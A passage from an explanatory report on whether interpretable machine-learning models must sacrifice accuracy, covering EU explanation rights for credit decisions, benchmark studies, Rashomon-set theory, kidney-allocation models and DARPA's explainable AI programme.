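The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. Article 86, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final decision. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, but not detecting financial fraud. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so after the Austrian case it will probably apply in lending mainly to decisions that involve a human.

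It is harder to say when the right begins. Before the law changed, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave the date as 2 August 2026. An amending regulation of July 2026, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the regulation left the general start date of August 2026 unchanged. The European Union's text of the regulation does not amend Article 86 either, so on paper the right already applies.

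Refused borrowers probably cannot use the Article 86 right yet, because the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk have been postponed until 2 December 2027. While the delay was still a proposal, the Council of the European Union published a document that addressed its effect on Article 86 and explained that the classification rules would not apply in the meantime. Until they apply, no credit-scoring system counts as high-risk, so the right does not cover any of them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same December 2027 date for high-risk uses of this kind.

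Some borrowers may wait even longer, because under the amended Article 111 the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before that date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but a private bank could keep an old scoring system outside the Act as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The consumer organisation BEUC, which had campaigned for Article 86, complains in *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* that people may spend years dealing with such systems without the protection they expected. The GDPR right from the Austrian case applies in the meantime.

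### Do these laws require an interpretable model?

These laws require lenders to give reasons, but none requires them to use an interpretable model. The laws differ in how demanding they are. American lenders must identify the factors that actually counted most against the applicant. European companies must explain what they did with a person's data in language the person can follow, and a counterfactual may be enough.

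Giving a counterfactual doesn't reduce accuracy, because the lender keeps its most accurate model and runs it a few more times. The American duty is harder to meet with a black box. Rudin points out that if a surrogate matches the original model 90% of the time, its explanations are wrong in the other 10% of cases. For a lender, that would be 1,000 of every 10,000 refusals. Even when the surrogate matches the model's decision, it may use different factors, as ProPublica's may have done for COMPAS, so the stated reasons could be wrong more often. A lender that cannot check the reasons may have to choose a simpler model to be sure of obeying the law.

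On the home-equity data, that choice would have reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Rudin, whose work has included financial risk, reports never having met a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. If this holds for most lenders, an interpretable model is the easiest way to comply, since the lender can read the reasons directly from the score. Lenders with richer data may lose more accuracy. They could reduce the loss by keeping a complex model but constraining it so that more debt or more missed payments never helps an applicant. This would make its counterfactuals safer to act on, though it would not reveal whether the model deducts points for living in a particular district.

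## Comparisons across hundreds of datasets

The home-equity contest involved a single dataset, but Rudin makes the general claim that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict. The claim is strongest for structured data whose features mean something to people, such as a patient's age or a borrower's missed payments. On such data, Rudin writes, complex classifiers often do no better than logistic regression or a rule list once analysts have prepared the data properly.

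A readable model can overtake a black box that was slightly ahead at the start, because it helps analysts repair their data. It helped the team do this in the New York power-grid project described earlier, where the data combined free-text trouble tickets, manhole inspections and accounting records of cables going back to the 1890s. When the data was held constant, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team's most accurate models were small ones whose features it had refined over several rounds of repairs.

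Benchmarks cannot test this part of the argument, because they run every algorithm on the same fixed data, which nobody can repair. Rudin and colleagues raise this objection to static datasets in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that shares its title with Molnar's textbook. But they also make two claims that benchmarks can test: that interpretable models generally lose no accuracy even on static data, and that most algorithms perform similarly on tabular data.

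*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a much earlier finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often reach over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. This can still leave a noticeable gap. Suppose predictive power means improvement over guessing, and a complex model cuts the error rate from 50% to 10%. A simple model with 90% of that improvement would have an error rate of 14%, so it would make 40% more errors than the complex model.

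### Ninety datasets and a limit of seven

One direct test of the trade-off used all 90 datasets in the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, a public collection of real and simulated tables, that have two possible outcomes. The researchers counted a model as interpretable only if it had at most seven parts, such as rules or coefficients, a limit they took from psychological work on how much people can hold in mind at once. The interpretable models were decision trees, logistic regressions and rule sets learned by Ripper, a 1995 algorithm. The black boxes were random forests, neural networks with one hidden layer and support vector machines with non-linear kernels, plus any trees, regressions or rule sets with more than 50 parts.

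The best black box beat the best interpretable model on 62 of the 90 datasets (68.89%). On the other 28, an interpretable model did at least as well. The gap was small on most datasets, but the black box was far ahead on a few and the interpretable model was far ahead on a few others. An average would describe hardly any of these cases well.

The researchers also trained small surrogates to imitate the best black box, since its predictions may contain less noise than the original labels. On average, these surrogates predicted the real outcomes slightly better than small models trained directly on the data, unlike the surrogate in Eshbaugh's insurance example. The benefit came from the datasets on which a black box had performed best. But the comparison favoured the surrogates, because the researchers chose the best of five kinds of surrogate and only three kinds of directly trained model.

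They also used the test scores to pick the winners, which makes every winner look better than it is, because the top score is partly due to luck. If several models are equally good and chance shifts each test score independently by about two percentage points, the best of three will look about 1.7 points better than it is, and the best of six about 2.5. The black boxes had more candidates, so this probably exaggerated their lead, especially on small datasets.

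The accuracy loss also depended on which models were compared. It might have been larger if the black boxes had included boosted trees, which are often the strongest conventional method for tabular data, or smaller if the interpretable models had included additive models. Rudin doubts that it is fair to compare a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate, and the same doubt applies to Ripper.

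### How the definition of "interpretable" changes the loss

The additive pneumonia model, with its 46 curves and ten pairs, would exceed the limit of seven, although a doctor can read each of its graphs. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) included such models in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, which compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on twenty tabular datasets. They tried many settings for each model, for a total of 68,500 runs, and found "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. An earlier study by members of the same group, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reached a similar conclusion with five additive models and six traditional ones. These results are evidence against the claim that interpretability always reduces accuracy, but black boxes could still be more accurate in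 most cases.

The experiments in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) show how much the trade-off depends on the definition of explainability. They cover ten classification datasets and 14 regression datasets, where the model predicts a quantity such as the number of bicycles people will rent. Boosted trees beat a plain additive model, which has one curve per feature, on 12 of the 14 regression datasets but only five of the ten classification datasets.

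The researchers then let a feature have several curves, each applying under simple conditions. In the bicycle model, for example, the hour of the day has one curve for working days, with peaks at commuting times, and another for days off, with a broad peak around midday. On the regression datasets where boosted trees had performed better, allowing one condition per curve closed a median of 17% of the gap, two conditions closed 37%, and three closed 49%. The models also became harder to read, because the typical number of interactions to track rose from about two to about ten.

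This series has no obvious point at which a model stops being interpretable. A researcher who accepts only plain additive models would report about twice the accuracy loss of one who allows three conditions per curve. A very strict limit on complexity makes some loss almost inevitable. As Rudin points out, anyone can create an artificial trade-off by removing parts of a complex model until its accuracy falls.

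Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, measured the effect of keeping models short. The proposed method is a logistic regression on a limited number of features and short patterns, such as a combination of two test results. Methods of this kind often begin by discarding features that reveal little about the outcome on their own, which can lose pairs that matter only in combination. Krishnamoorthy therefore scores each pair of features A and B by

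I(A, B; Y) − I(A; Y) − I(B; Y)

where Y is the outcome and I measures how much the features reveal about it. Suppose A and B are coin tosses and Y is whether they differ. Neither toss alone reveals anything about Y, but together they settle it, so the score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit.

These are the results for the study's 24 real datasets. LightGBM and XGBoost are programs that train boosted trees, and RuleFit combines rules taken from trees.

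| Model | Mean AUC | Mean number of components |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.909 | 3,051 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.908 | 2,278 |
| XGBoost | 0.908 | 1,674 |
| RuleFit | 0.900 | 133 |
| Compact model, patterns only | 0.900 | 140 |
| Compact model, with pair terms | 0.898 | 134 |

The explainable boosting machine, the additive method from the pneumonia study, did about as well as the boosted trees. The compact models' AUC was about 0.01 lower. Across all 40 datasets, including 16 artificial ones, the version with pair terms had 14 to 28 times fewer components than the boosted trees and the additive model, and its AUC was at most 0.014 lower. This version did best where the outcome depended on hidden pairs of features. On one artificial dataset with two such pairs among 100 features, it scored 0.960 and XGBoost scored 0.881, but Krishnamoorthy built that dataset to contain the kind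 of pattern the method is designed to find.

Krishnamoorthy acknowledges that the component counts are a rough guide to reading effort. In boosted trees, a component is the end of a branch, and nobody can make sense of thousands of those. In the additive model, it is one entry in a lookup table, which a reader sees as a small step on a graph, so the 2,278 entries are much easier to read than one would expect from the count. On these datasets, a user who is content with graphs would give up almost no accuracy compared with boosted trees, while one who needs a short list of patterns would give up about 0.01 in AUC.

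### Comparing interpretable models with each other

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets from the Penn collection, testing nine on 137 regression datasets and seven on 79 classification datasets. In regression, the ranking was stable, led by explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a mathematical formula that fits the data. Measurable properties of a dataset, such as how close its patterns are to straight lines, also helped predict which method would do better. In classification, the ranking changed from one dataset to the next, and the same properties did not reliably predict which method would do better, so it makes sense to try several kinds of interpretable classifier.

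Methods that search for especially compact models, such as the optimal trees mentioned earlier, took much longer to train, which Billa and colleagues describe as an "interpretability tax." The extra time hardly matters to a hospital that trains one model a year, but it matters more to researchers who have to train many versions. This study needed more than 700,000 training runs.

The study is large, but it cannot measure the trade-off because it included no black-box models. For example, if the best interpretable model has an AUC of 0.85 on some dataset, the best black box might also score 0.85, in which case nothing is lost, or it might score 0.95, which would be a large loss. The study is still useful for choosing which interpretable methods to include in a fair comparison.

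### Foundation models for tables

Boosted trees were long the standard choice for tables, but newer black boxes called tabular foundation models now outperform them. The developer Neuralk-AI describes how they work in *Seldon TFM family* (2026). Developers train such a model once, usually on a vast number of artificial tables. The model then takes a new table's rows with known outcomes as input and predicts the outcomes of the other rows without further training. Its weights stay the same for every table, so studying them would reveal nothing about a particular bank's borrowers.

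TabArena, a public benchmark with 51 datasets, rates models using the Elo system familiar from chess. The gap between two ratings gives the expected chance that one model beats the other on a dataset, and as *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) explains, a random forest with default settings serves as the reference point at 1,000. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a lead of d points wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

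In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) reproduce the ratings of all 99 entries from autumn 2026. The ten highest-rated entries are all tabular foundation models.

| Entry | All 51 datasets | 38 classification | 13 regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated foundation model | 1,957 | 1,929 | 2,395 |
| XGBoost | 1,359 | 1,365 | 1,444 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |

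Overall, the top model leads the explainable boosting machine by 703 rating points, so it should win on about 98% of datasets. XGBoost would beat this additive model on about 65% of datasets, including about 59% of those for classification and 84% of those for regression. This fits the earlier finding that plain additive models fall behind boosted trees mainly in regression. The table shows each method's strongest version, which combines several trained models. A single tuned explainable boosting machine, which is easier to read, has an overall rating of 1,220.

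Elo ratings count narrow and wide wins alike, so TabArena also reports how much lower the best entry's error is than each model's, averaged across datasets. The average gap is 20.6% for the explainable boosting machine, 17.8% for XGBoost and 4.4% for the top-rated model. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. If the explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.90 on such a dataset, an error 20.6% lower would mean an AUC of about 0.92.

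Boosted trees and additive models perform fairly similarly, especially in classification, but foundation models do much better than both. Their lead weakens the claim that most algorithms perform similarly on tabular data. The benchmark does not test Rudin's argument about repairing data.

The gap has also grown. When *TabArena* (2025) introduced the benchmark, the highest-rated model had 1,569 points and the explainable boosting machine 1,292, so the top model would be expected to win on about 83% of datasets. The gap has grown since then because the models competing with additive models have improved. A finding that an interpretable model matches the best black box can therefore go out of date. The comparisons for pneumonia, reoffending and home-equity loans predate tabular foundation models, so they don't show whether an interpretable model would still match the best available.

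### Making a foundation model inspectable

Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, tried to make these models easier to check. They replaced the last step of a foundation model called TabICL with a weighted average of known outcomes:

prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Each y is the outcome of a past case, coded as 0 or 1, and w is its weight, which is larger for cases more similar to the new one. The weights add up to 1. If the model relies equally on five past patients, four of whom had diabetes, it gives the new patient a 0.8 probability of diabetes. A doctor could look up those five patients and judge whether they are good comparisons.

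On 55 classification datasets, three versions of the modified model were 82.8% to 82.9% accurate, compared with 83.05% for a single run of the original model and 83.33% when the original was averaged over many runs. But one of the more accurate versions spread its weights as if it were using about 29% of the past cases equally. With 1,000 past cases, someone would need to examine roughly 290 to check one prediction. Limiting the model to five cases reduced its accuracy to 81.28%, which is about 180 more mistakes per 10,000 predictions than a single run of the original.

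Even with five cases, the model remains partly a black box, because a neural network decides which cases count as similar. On a diabetes dataset, the patients it selected resembled the new patient most closely in blood glucose and body mass index, which are major risk factors. This pattern is encouraging, but it does not explain why the network selected any particular patient.

TabICL is no longer among the best models. Its rating on TabArena's classification datasets is 1,405, more than 500 points below the leader's. An inspectable version that nearly matches TabICL is therefore probably much less accurate than the best black box now available.

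### The cost of readable rules in kidney allocation

Accuracy figures do not measure the consequences of the extra mistakes. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, estimated these consequences for donated kidneys in the United States. Transplant organisations offer each kidney to patients in a fixed order of priority. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors never reach a patient, and many deteriorate during the search. Skipping patients speeds up the search but is unfair to them. The researchers therefore predicted whether a patient would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers, so that organisations could skip patients only when necessary.

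They set the penalty for keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the queue at 1 and the penalty for leaving the queue unnecessarily at 0.5. If p is the probability of early acceptance, the expected penalty is 1 − p for staying and 0.5p for leaving. Staying is better when p is at least 2/3.

The system uses two interpretable models, a decision tree and a set of 80 rules taken from a random forest. Each model gives a range for p and recommends an action only if the whole range is above or below 2/3. If neither model recommends an action, or they recommend opposite actions, the decision would normally go to a human expert, but the study used boosted trees instead.

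On 21,574 test kidneys, the interpretable models made 93.5% of the decisions. The system's average cost was 9.1% higher than with boosted trees alone (0.143 against 0.131), and its accuracy was slightly lower (0.802 against 0.815). Both interpretable models recommended the same action for 79% of the kidneys, and for these the average cost was only 4.8% higher than with boosted trees. About two-thirds of the extra cost came from the 14% of kidneys for which only one model made a recommendation. Leaving these to the boosted trees too would reduce the overall increase from 9.1% to about 3%, but the interpretable models would then make only 79% of the decisions.

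Among 2,738 discarded kidneys outside the highest-risk category, the researchers' system would have flagged 1,920 for faster placement, and the boosted trees 2,079. The difference of 159 is an upper limit on how many more of these kidneys the boosted trees could have saved, because not every flagged kidney would have found a recipient.

All these figures treat past decisions as correct. If transplant centres wrongly turned down a certain kind of kidney, a model gains accuracy by predicting that they will do so again. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare 113 of the readable rules with medical research. The agent recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of these eight concerned kidneys with signs of acute injury, which recent studies suggest may last as long as others after a transplant. Doctors would still need to review these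 suggestions. If the agent is right, the readable rules would have helped people find a fault in the data, as in Rudin's power-grid project. As with the asthma term in the pneumonia model, correcting the rules would improve the decisions but lower measured accuracy, because the rules would still be scored against the past decisions.

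## Why a simple model can match a complex one

Readable models matched black boxes on many of the benchmark datasets and fell well behind on others. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, explain how both results can occur. They treat interpretability as a constraint that requires the learning algorithm to choose only from the models in a large class that count as interpretable. Their argument works for any definition of "interpretable", as long as which models qualify doesn't depend on the training data.

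### How a restriction can reduce errors

A learned model's error on new cases has two parts. The approximation error is the error rate of the best model in the class the algorithm chooses from. The algorithm could be sure of finding that model only with unlimited data. With limited data, it partly fits the data's accidental features, and the extra error this causes is the estimation error.

A restriction can never reduce the approximation error, because the larger class contains all the interpretable models too. But it can reduce the estimation error, because a smaller class offers fewer ways to fit accidents. In this invented example, the simple class is part of the complex one:

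| | Simple class | Complex class |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 14% | 10% |
| Estimation error with little data | 2% | 8% |
| Total with little data | 16% | 18% |
| Estimation error with much data | 0.5% | 1% |
| Total with much data | 14.5% | 11% |

The simple model makes two fewer mistakes per 100 cases than the complex one when there is little data, but 3.5 more when there is a lot. Two studies of the same kinds of model can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the trade-off and both be right.

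How much data counts as "much" depends on the capacity of the class. One measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the models can label in every possible way. Straight lines can divide three points in all eight ways, provided the points are not in a row, but they cannot divide any four points in all 16 ways, so their VC dimension is 3. In the standard theory, the upper limit on estimation error is roughly proportional to

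√(capacity / number of examples)

A class of models with nine times the capacity has a limit three times as high, and halving the limit takes four times as much data. Real algorithms often do much better than these limits.

The complex class has less of a disadvantage when its best model is almost perfect, because the limit can then shrink in proportion to capacity / examples, without the square root. Suppose the simple class has a capacity of 100, the complex class has a capacity of 900, and there are 10,000 examples. Ignoring constants, the limit for the simple class is 0.1 with the square root. The limit for the complex class is 0.3 with the square root but only 0.09 without it. This fits the success of complex networks on images, where the right label is rarely in doubt.

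In practice, people often decide whether they can understand a model by looking at it after training. Their judgement then depends on the training data, so the argument does not apply. Dziugaite and colleagues leave this case as an open problem.

### Breiman's two observations

Breiman (2001) observed that accuracy and simplicity conflict, and called this the Occam dilemma. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. Forests made fewer errors than single trees on all ten datasets he tested. The error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4% on a letter-recognition task and from 17.1% to 6.2% on handwritten digits, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on a diabetes dataset. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works.

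Breiman also observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictors from 30 variables, and many of the resulting models usually come within 1% of the lowest error. Each gives a different impression of which variables matter. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random weights, as in Burrell's digit example, and found 32 distinct solutions that were about equally accurate.

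Rudin argues that the second observation undermines the first. If a dataset has many different good models, some of them are likely to be simple. In Rudin's view, Breiman missed them because he considered only linear models and trees grown by CART, his 1984 method. CART picks its questions by rules of thumb instead of searching for the best tree overall, so other small trees may avoid its mistakes. Linear models are also more limited than some other simple models. For instance, they cannot represent a risk of reoffending that falls with age and then levels off, but an additive model can.

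Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), made a similar objection when Breiman's essay appeared. He had found that models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well on test data, and that a large scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that the company's method was an exception.

In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), Rudin, Zhong and colleagues show the Rashomon effect in the home-equity data from FICO's 2018 challenge. They measured how much each model's loss rose when they scrambled one feature's values.

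| Model | AUC | Outside risk score scrambled | Recent credit inquiries scrambled | Share of credit in use scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.789 | +18% | +1% | +3% |
| Support vector machine (non-linear) | 0.799 | +15% | +1% | +12% |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | +2% | +2% | +23% |
| Duke's two-layer model | 0.806 | +1% | +8% | 0% |

The AUCs are too close to rank the models reliably, but the models depend on quite different features. Even simpler models did about as well. A tree with seven end points, which works entirely through combinations of features, was about 72% accurate. An additive model with 11 features and no combinations was 72.3% accurate.

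### The Rashomon set and the Rashomon ratio

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn this idea into mathematics. For a class of models F, they define the Rashomon set as

{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

Here L(f) is the loss of model f on the training data, f̂ is the model with the lowest loss, and θ is a tolerance the researcher chooses. If the best model has an error rate of 30% and θ is 0.05, the set contains every model in the class with an error rate of at most 35%. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of the class. If 2,000 of 100,000 models are in the set, the ratio is 2%.

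Suppose the interpretable models were a random sample of those 100,000. A sample of 262 would then have a 99.5% chance of including a good model. With a ratio of 0.1%, the sample would need 5,156 models for the same chance. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that this is artificial, since nobody chooses simple models at random. Real ratios are also far smaller. For decision trees with seven levels, they treated a ratio of about 10⁻³⁷ percent as large. At that ratio, a random sample would need more than 10³⁹ trees to be likely to include a good one.

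Their main argument therefore relies on how simple models are spread among complex ones. It uses these assumptions:

- Every model in the Rashomon set has a simple neighbour, meaning a simple model within some distance δ of it. Distance here measures how much two models' outputs differ.
- The loss is smooth, so models that are close together have similar losses. For some fixed number K, two models at distance d differ in loss by at most K × d.
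- The Rashomon set is large enough to contain whole balls of models, where a ball consists of every model within δ of a central one.

Under the first assumption, each ball contains at least one simple model. If four balls fit into the set without overlapping, the set contains at least four simple models, and a larger set has room for more.

The result depends largely on the assumption about neighbours. If K is 1, δ is 0.03 and θ is 0.05, the best complex model has a simple neighbour whose loss is at most 0.03 higher. This is less than θ, so the neighbour belongs to the Rashomon set, however small the set is. A large set helps mainly when the neighbours are further away. The smoothness assumption can fail if the loss is a count of mistakes, because a tiny change in a score can reverse a prediction.

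Another theorem in the study assumes that, across the whole population, at least one simple model's error is within a small margin γ of the best complex model's. If so, the best simple model's training error will probably exceed the best complex model's true error by no more than γ plus a small allowance for chance. With 10,000 examples, that allowance is about 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. But nobody can check the assumption directly, because the population includes unseen cases.

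The researchers looked for indirect evidence in 38 public datasets. They estimated each dataset's Rashomon ratio by sampling seven-level trees, and trained five kinds of model, from logistic regression to boosted trees. Where the ratio was largest, all five had training results within about five percentage points of one another, and each did about as well on new data as in training. This suggests an easy test. If several standard algorithms perform similarly, it is probably worth searching for an interpretable model. But a five-point gap would mean 500 extra mistakes in 10,000 decisions, several times the differences at issue in the home-equity contest.

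### Why noise helps simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, ask why so many datasets have large Rashomon ratios. Their answer is noise in the outcomes, which is common in data about people, such as records of reoffending. They cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are noisy. Their explanation has four steps:

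1. Noise makes a model's loss more variable. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of cases and 20% of the labels then flip at random. Its measured error rate becomes 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%. The variance of its loss, which is the error rate times the success rate, rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
2. A more variable loss widens the likely gap between training and test results. The main term in the researchers' formula grows with the square root of the variance, so in this example it grows by about 46% if nothing else changes.
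3. Analysts notice the gap when they test the model on withheld data, and choose a simpler class. The researchers imitated this on four real datasets. As they added noise, withheld data favoured trees with fewer levels.
4. Good models make up a larger share of the simpler class. When trees gain a level, the number of bad trees grows faster than the number of good ones. The researchers proved this for decision trees under certain assumptions. They also calculated ratios for 19 datasets, using trees with one to seven levels or linear models with one to four features, and the ratios fell as the models became more complex.

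These steps show why an analyst with noisy data tends to end up with a simple class in which good models are common, but not that noise adds good models to a fixed class. To test this, Semenova and colleagues ran another experiment on 12 datasets. They flipped up to 25% of the labels, repeated this 25 times at each noise level, and listed all the good trees with up to four levels. On average, the number of good trees rose with noise. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for this link is mostly experimental, though they proved that adding noise to the features raises the ratio for one type of linear regression.

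Simple arithmetic suggests one reason for the result. If a share ρ of labels flips at random, a model with error rate e has a measured error rate of

ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × e

With 20% of labels flipped, the error rates of 14% and 10% from the earlier example become 28.4% and 26%. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4, so a researcher who tolerates a gap of 3 points would now count the simple model as equally good.

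Whether the simple model is as good as the complex one depends on the source of the noise. If luck partly determines the outcomes, the complex model's advantage really is smaller. But if clerks recorded some outcomes wrongly, the simple model still makes four more real mistakes per 100 cases, and the faulty labels hide some of them. Arrest records contain some recording errors like these.

### The price of interpretability as a curve

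The accuracy lost by using a simpler model depends on how much complexity a user will accept. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) proposes replacing a single figure for this loss with a curve that shows the lowest error any model can reach at each level of complexity. The paper measures complexity by the number of small steps needed to build the model, such as changing one weight in a regression or adding one question to a decision tree.

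Their main example predicts average test scores at Californian schools. It starts from a linear model that uses only the percentage of pupils who qualify for subsidised lunches. The researchers improved it in four steps:

| Step | Change | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting model | 0.122 |
| 1 | Add average income in the district | 0.122 |
| 2 | Reduce the weight on subsidised lunches | 0.117 |
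| 3 | Add the percentage of pupils learning English | 0.099 |
| 4 | Add spending per pupil | 0.097 |

The best linear model with all ten features has an error of 0.095, so four steps achieve more than 90% of the possible improvement. Stopping there leaves the error 0.002 higher. The curve covers only linear models, so it does not show how much a random forest would lower the error.

The order of the steps matters too, even when the final formula is the same. In a small example, Bertsimas and colleagues estimate children's ages with a formula that adds 2.12 times height and subtracts 0.94 times weight, after putting both on a common scale. Introducing height first gives the reader a rough but sensible model, while introducing weight first gives one in which heavier children are younger. The weight-only model has an error of 4.74, more than twice the error of using no features (2.04).

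The researchers therefore let users decide how much the intermediate models count. Their measure of how hard a model is to interpret is

γ × c₁ + γ² × c₂ + … + γᴷ × c_K

where c₁ to c_K are the errors after each of K steps. A large γ favours models with few steps, while a small γ favours models that are already accurate after the first steps. Each choice produces a different curve, so the price of interpretability depends on what the user finds easy to follow.

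### When no simple model is close enough

The argument from Rashomon sets fails if no simple model comes close to the best complex one. Semenova and colleagues warn that seven-level trees may represent complex models poorly on data such as images. The large gaps on some of the benchmark tables suggest the problem extends beyond images.

Rudin and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that any set of boosted trees is equivalent to a single deeper tree. This is true, but the single tree may be too large to read, because a tree with 20 levels can have more than a million end points. Their stronger evidence is that a tree with about five levels performs similarly to boosted trees on many tabular datasets.

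A Rashomon set also depends on which models the researcher includes. A simple model drops out of the set if a new black box lowers the best error rate by more than the tolerance. Tabular foundation models may have lowered it that much on some datasets.

### Why a simple model can be hard to find

Even when a good simple model exists, finding it may take too much computing. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule with three alternatives, such as "approve if (A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F)". No efficient algorithm can learn every rule of this form from examples unless the problem classes RP and NP are the same, and most computer scientists believe they are different.

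The task becomes manageable if the algorithm is allowed to write the rule in another form. For instance, "(A and B) or C or D" is equivalent to "(A or C or D) and (B or C or D)". With 20 yes-or-no features, there are at most 64,000 such groups. If some rule with three alternatives fits the data perfectly, an algorithm can start with all 64,000 groups and delete each one that at least one approved applicant fails to satisfy. The result is easy to compute but much harder to read. A nine-condition rule, with three alternatives of three conditions each, can turn into 27 groups with 81 conditions.

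This result applies to the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. Finding the seven-leaf tree for the home-equity data took 8.1 seconds.

Some programs can now list every good model in a simple class. One produced the 1,365 best small trees for the COMPAS data, so a user could look for one that treats groups more equally or in which an extra offence never lowers the predicted risk. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) cautions that complete lists are possible only for fairly simple classes. For rule-based models, the methods scale poorly to a wider tolerance, more candidate rules or longer rule sets. For black boxes, researchers can only sample the good models.

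### Different reasons for the same person

Having many good models also creates a problem for the person who receives a decision, because the reason they are given can depend on which model the lender chose. A lender that uses logistic regression on the home-equity data may tell a refused applicant that they are using too much of their available credit. If the lender had chosen the Duke model, which is about as accurate, that feature would hardly have mattered, and the reason might have been recent credit inquiries instead. Both models are readable, and each explanation would be faithful to its model, so interpretability does not remove the problem.

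*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites two findings. Brunet and colleagues showed that models with almost the same accuracy can have contradictory explanations, so that a feature counts for a person in one model and against them in another. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed that a counterfactual explanation that holds for one model may not hold for an equally good one.

Equally good models can also give different decisions for the same case, and noisier data make more of these differences possible. Semenova and colleagues derive an upper limit on the average share of cases on which two different sets of predictions from the Rashomon set differ. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the limit is about 8% when the best model's error rate is 2%, but about 45% when it is 30%. The actual share may be much lower. Still, on the noisy problems where simple models compete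 best, a person's result may also depend most on which good model an institution chose. A lender could reduce this risk by running borderline applications through several good models and sending an application to a loan officer when the results differ.

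## DARPA's programme and explanations added after training

An institution that wants to keep its most accurate model can try to explain it after training, rather than look for a simple model that performs equally well. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invested in both approaches through its Explainable AI programme, a four-year project that began in May 2017. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the programme aimed to make models more explainable "while maintaining a high level of learning performance", and to help people understand these systems and trust them to the right degree. The intended users included intelligence analysts, who must decide which of a system's many alerts to pursue.

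### A chart without measurements

The programme's widely copied chart plots learning performance against explainability. It shows deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable technique, and decision trees as the least accurate and most explainable. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe this trade-off as an apparent "inherent tension".

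Rudin objects that no data lie behind the chart and that neither axis has a scale. The chart therefore doesn't show how much a decision tree and a random forest differ in accuracy, or on which task. With real measurements, it would be nearly flat for the home-equity loans and probably steep for photographs. DARPA presented the chart as an illustration rather than a finding, though people copy it as evidence for the trade-off. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, labels the explainability axis "notional", and Gunning and Aha use the same word for the whole graph.

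DARPA funded three strategies. "Deep explanation" alters a neural network so that it learns more understandable features or produces explanations along with its answers. "Interpretable models" uses new techniques to learn models with a more readable structure. "Model induction" builds a surrogate for a finished black box by experimenting with it. Eleven teams built systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The evaluation plan was to compare each system with and without its explanations, and with a leading system that could not produce any.

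Turek summarises the programme's results for DARPA in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. The user studies had about 12,700 participants, who generally preferred systems that explained their decisions. Guided Zoom, an explanation technique developed at Berkeley, also made an image classifier more accurate. It compares the part of an image that led to a prediction with the evidence the network relied on in training, and can correct the prediction if they don't match. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

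Guided Zoom shows that work on explanation need not reduce accuracy, but the underlying network is still a black box. Turek's slides also reproduce the chart, with a second set of points for the programme's own techniques. The chart is still labelled "notional", so it does not show how far those techniques improved explainability.

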